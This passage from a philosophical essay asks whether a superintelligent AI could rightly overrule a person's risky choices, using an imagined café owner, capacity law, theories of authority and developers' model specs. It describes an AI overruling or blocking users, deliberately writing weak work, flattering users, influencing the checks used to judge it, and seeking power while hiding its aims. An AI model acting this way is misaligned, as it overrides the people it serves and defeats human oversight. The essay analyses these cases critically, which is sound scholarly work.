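The AI might instead claim to have found an impairment that doctors had missed. Suppose it traced Ms Cole's optimism to the way her brain responds to the prospect of a reward, and classed this as a disturbance. The Act does not define "disturbance". The best reply is that the Law Commission kept the requirement of an impairment or disturbance to protect people who make unusual or unwise decisions, and the requirement could not protect them if ordinary optimism met it.

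Ms Cole would be less safe in Ireland. The test there does not require an impairment, so healthy adults have to rely for protection on the limits to what they must understand. The UN committee's approach would protect both disabled people and healthy adults.

Under present English law, the AI could not show that Ms Cole lacks capacity, but *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the law would stay the same. Kolt considers AI agents that write, interpret and enforce law, and warns that they might produce laws people cannot obey, such as a duty to guard against "an unfathomable number of risks". Much existing law relies on human standards, such as the "reasonable person" in the law of negligence. Kolt does not discuss mental capacity, but "reasonably foreseeable" is a standard of the same kind. AI judges could gradually come to interpret it by what AI systems can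 foresee, without Parliament amending the Act. Kolt also expects AI agents in different legal roles to share a few underlying models, so the judge hearing Ms Cole's appeal might share the assessor's idea of what is foreseeable.

As Kolt points out, companies and governments already have abilities that no individual has, and the law has controlled them with mixed success. But Ms Cole can at least take a company to court and have a human judge read its contract.

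A finding of incapacity would not stop her from being a legal person, so she would still own her savings even if someone else controlled them. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, explains that legal systems recognise natural persons simply because they are human. He adds that the question may one day be whether AI systems recognise us.

### Whether knowing better gives authority

Regardless of the law, the AI might be morally entitled to overrule Ms Cole because its judgement is better. The most promising argument for this draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority. On this view, an authority is legitimate over someone if she would follow the reasons she already has better by obeying it than by using her own judgement. Ms Cole already has reasons to avoid bankruptcy, so the AI meets this condition if she would act on them more successfully by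 obeying it about business.

Raz adds that the matter must be one where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself. Ms Cole probably cares more about taking the right dose of a medicine than about working it out herself, so the AI could have authority over that. Most people feel differently about whom to marry. The café falls between the two, because it is partly a financial bet and partly a choice about how to spend her life. English law in effect treats every refusal of medical treatment by a capable adult as a matter to decide for oneself, so Mr Reid's doctor has no authority over him, even though he would serve his own reasons better by obeying her.

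The political philosopher David Estlund denies that superior knowledge gives anyone the right to rule. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". A dietitian who knows what her neighbour should eat has no right to lock his fridge. Similarly, Ms Cole could accept that the AI is right about the café and still question its authority to decide for her.

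Estlund's reply doesn't rule out that something besides knowledge could give the AI authority, such as Ms Cole appointing it. A follower of Raz could also say that its authority comes from how well it serves Ms Cole's own reasons, not from its knowledge alone. The dispute is then about whether unrequested help can give the helper a right to be obeyed. The locked fridge suggests that it cannot, at least among adults who can ask for help when they want it.

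Rost considers Raz's view the most promising basis for AI authority, because people would only have to judge the AI's record, without understanding its reasoning. Rost doubts that they could judge it. An AI with authority would change events so much that people could hardly tell what would have happened without it, and it could anticipate and influence the measures they used to judge it.

The café owners were free to ignore the AI's forecasts, which is the only reason people know that 970 out of 1,000 were correct. If the AI stopped everyone it expected to fail, nobody would find out whether they would have failed, and its forecasts could get worse without anyone noticing. A government could check the forecasts by letting a random tenth of these people go ahead, but it would then have to explain to the rest why they may not.

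Rost's own subject is public institutions. The paper imagines an AI with limited authority, for example to check that countries are keeping to a treaty. Humans could suspend it and would have to renew its mandate periodically. Even if the AI tries to do what its mandate requires, Rost finds that the arrangement fails at least four of six tests. Better institutions might deal with two of the problems, which are that the AI's powers would tend to grow and that too much would depend on a single system. Rost thinks that the other two need new political theory:

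- Citizens should be able to assess the reasons for the power that others hold over them. Researchers may find ways to see an AI's reasoning, but it could still be too complex for any human mind to follow.
- The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if he never uses it. It is unclear how people could control an AI that is far more capable than they are.

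On Pettit's view, Ms Cole would be unfree even if the AI approved of her café, because she could open it only with permission.

Rost also observes that the usual checks on experts work independently of one another. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target and can replace the bank's leaders. With a superintelligent AI, these checks would fail together, because each depends on people being able to evaluate what the AI does. Capacity law has the same weakness. Mrs Justice Lieven could read Dr Sheehan's report on BW and notice a question he had not asked, but a judge could not expect to notice what was missing from a superintelligent assessor's report.

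One objection is that Rost's tests come from democratic theory, so an AI beyond human understanding was bound to fail them. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the tests can distinguish good human institutions from bad ones, but it is weaker evidence that they are fair to an AI. Someone who cares only about outcomes could reject the tests, but would still need a way to measure outcomes without relying on the AI.

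### What developers tell their AI systems

Today's AI assistants have no authority over their users, but they can warn, argue or refuse to help. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *Positive Alignment* that AI systems should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They want models that can, when necessary, resist a user's short-term preferences that conflict with her stated long-term goals. If Ms Cole had told such a model that she wanted to save, it might object when she asked for £100 today instead of £130 tomorrow.

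Laukkonen and colleagues contrast guidance a user has authorised with "technocratic imposition", in which others set her goals for her. Authorised guidance resembles the mathematics professor's request that her psychiatrist overrule her, and raises the same doubt about which of a person's wishes should prevail. They ask, but do not answer, when an AI may go against a user's wishes for the sake of long-term goals she has only implied. It also matters a great deal how the AI resists. An assistant that refuses to help with the lease is like a surgeon who won't perform an operation he thinks wrong for his patient, whereas one that blocked Ms Cole's payment to the landlord would be overruling her.

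Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its assistant to behave, asks Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". For example, if a user wants to fix a software bug in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns but should then do it the user's way. By the same approach, Claude would warn Ms Cole about the café and then help her with the lease. Anthropic also wants Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and admits that deciding how much latitude users should have is difficult. Unless something suggests otherwise, Claude should treat a user as a fairly trustworthy adult, which works rather like a rebuttable presumption.

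thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes another of the rules. If Claude holds back on a task, it must make this clear and not pass off deliberately poor work as its best. Without that rule, an assistant could overrule Ms Cole by writing her a weak business plan, and she would never know.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), aims, among other things, to prevent serious harm to users. OpenAI's announcement *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes part of the document as balancing users' autonomy with precautions against facilitating harm or abuse. One rule tells the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm without overstepping or being judgemental, but a bankruptcy up to three years away is not imminent. Anthropic therefore states the user's right to decide more directly than OpenAI, which describes a balance. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*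 adds that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can challenge it. Rost's argument implies that this would become much harder with a superintelligent system.

Neither company claims that its models always follow these rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on rules published by three developers. When each company's own model judged the answers, Anthropic scored about 82% for following its own rules, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. The companies have since released newer models, and Anthropic has replaced the 2023 constitution used in the test. The scores cover rules of every kind, so they do not show how well models respect a user's risky choices.

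Most models scored badly on OpenAI's rule about imminent harm. When Ahmed and colleagues looked at why, they found that the judging models had marked down answers that explained how to perform CPR, which might have saved a life, because the rule called for a disclaimer and generic advice. They also mention an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o more likely to flatter users, contrary to the company's rules. An assistant that praised Ms Cole's plan to please her would leave the decision to her but withhold the warning she needed to make it well.

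### Which reasons for protecting unwise decisions survive

Mill's argument that people know their own interests best is weakened the most if an AI knows those interests better. The AI may understand Ms Cole's finances and habits better than she does, and may predict how she will feel in ten years. But some of what she wants may not be settled yet. Suppose it predicts that if she opens the café she will be glad she tried, even after going bankrupt, and that if she keeps her job she will be glad she was careful. Both forecasts could be right, and she would still have to choose between the two. Mill also relied on people caring more about their own well-being than others do. An AI could know what was good for Ms Cole without caring about it, so that part of his argument weakens only if the AI is trustworthy.

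The argument from learning may weaken too, because Ms Cole has less need to learn about business if good advice will always be available. But she would need practice in making decisions if the advice might stop, or if she had to judge whether the AI still deserved her trust.

Better forecasts make it easier to argue for overruling one choice, such as Mr Reid's, to preserve his ability to make many others, because the AI could be almost certain of the result. But they don't make choosing for oneself less valuable, and no forecast could refute the reply that others must respect the choices he actually makes.

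The argument from equal standing does not require Mr Reid's judgement to be as good as his doctor's, so the wider gap between him and an AI does not refute it. The AI raises a different difficulty because the argument is about adults who are one another's equals, and an AI that overruled everyone alike would not rank any human below another. Conly could use this to answer the charge of insult. But the people who gave the AI its power would still have decided that other adults should not run their own lives, and Cholbi's complaint about intrusion on a person's will does not depend on who intrudes. Bromwich and Millum's argument from responsibility also holds, as long as Ms Cole understands roughly what she is risking and bears the loss herself.

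Mill's warning about misuse covers both mistakes and abuse. A superintelligent AI should make fewer mistakes. The imaginary court saved nine people like Mr Reid for every Jehovah's Witness it wrongly overruled, and an AI might save 999. But the AI, or the people who controlled it, could still abuse the power to overrule, and greater ability would make the abuse more effective. This argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether the AI and the people who control it are trustworthy, and whether anyone else could tell.

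Anthropic uses similar reasoning when it asks Claude not to undermine human oversight during the current period of AI development, even when Claude is confident that it is right. Flawed training could have given Claude harmful values or mistaken views. The rule protects people with proper authority to supervise AI, not every user's right to run her own life, but the reason behind it also applies to Ms Cole. An AI seeking power over her might give her the same accurate advice about the café as one trying to help her, and she might not discover the difference until the AI no longer needed her agreement.
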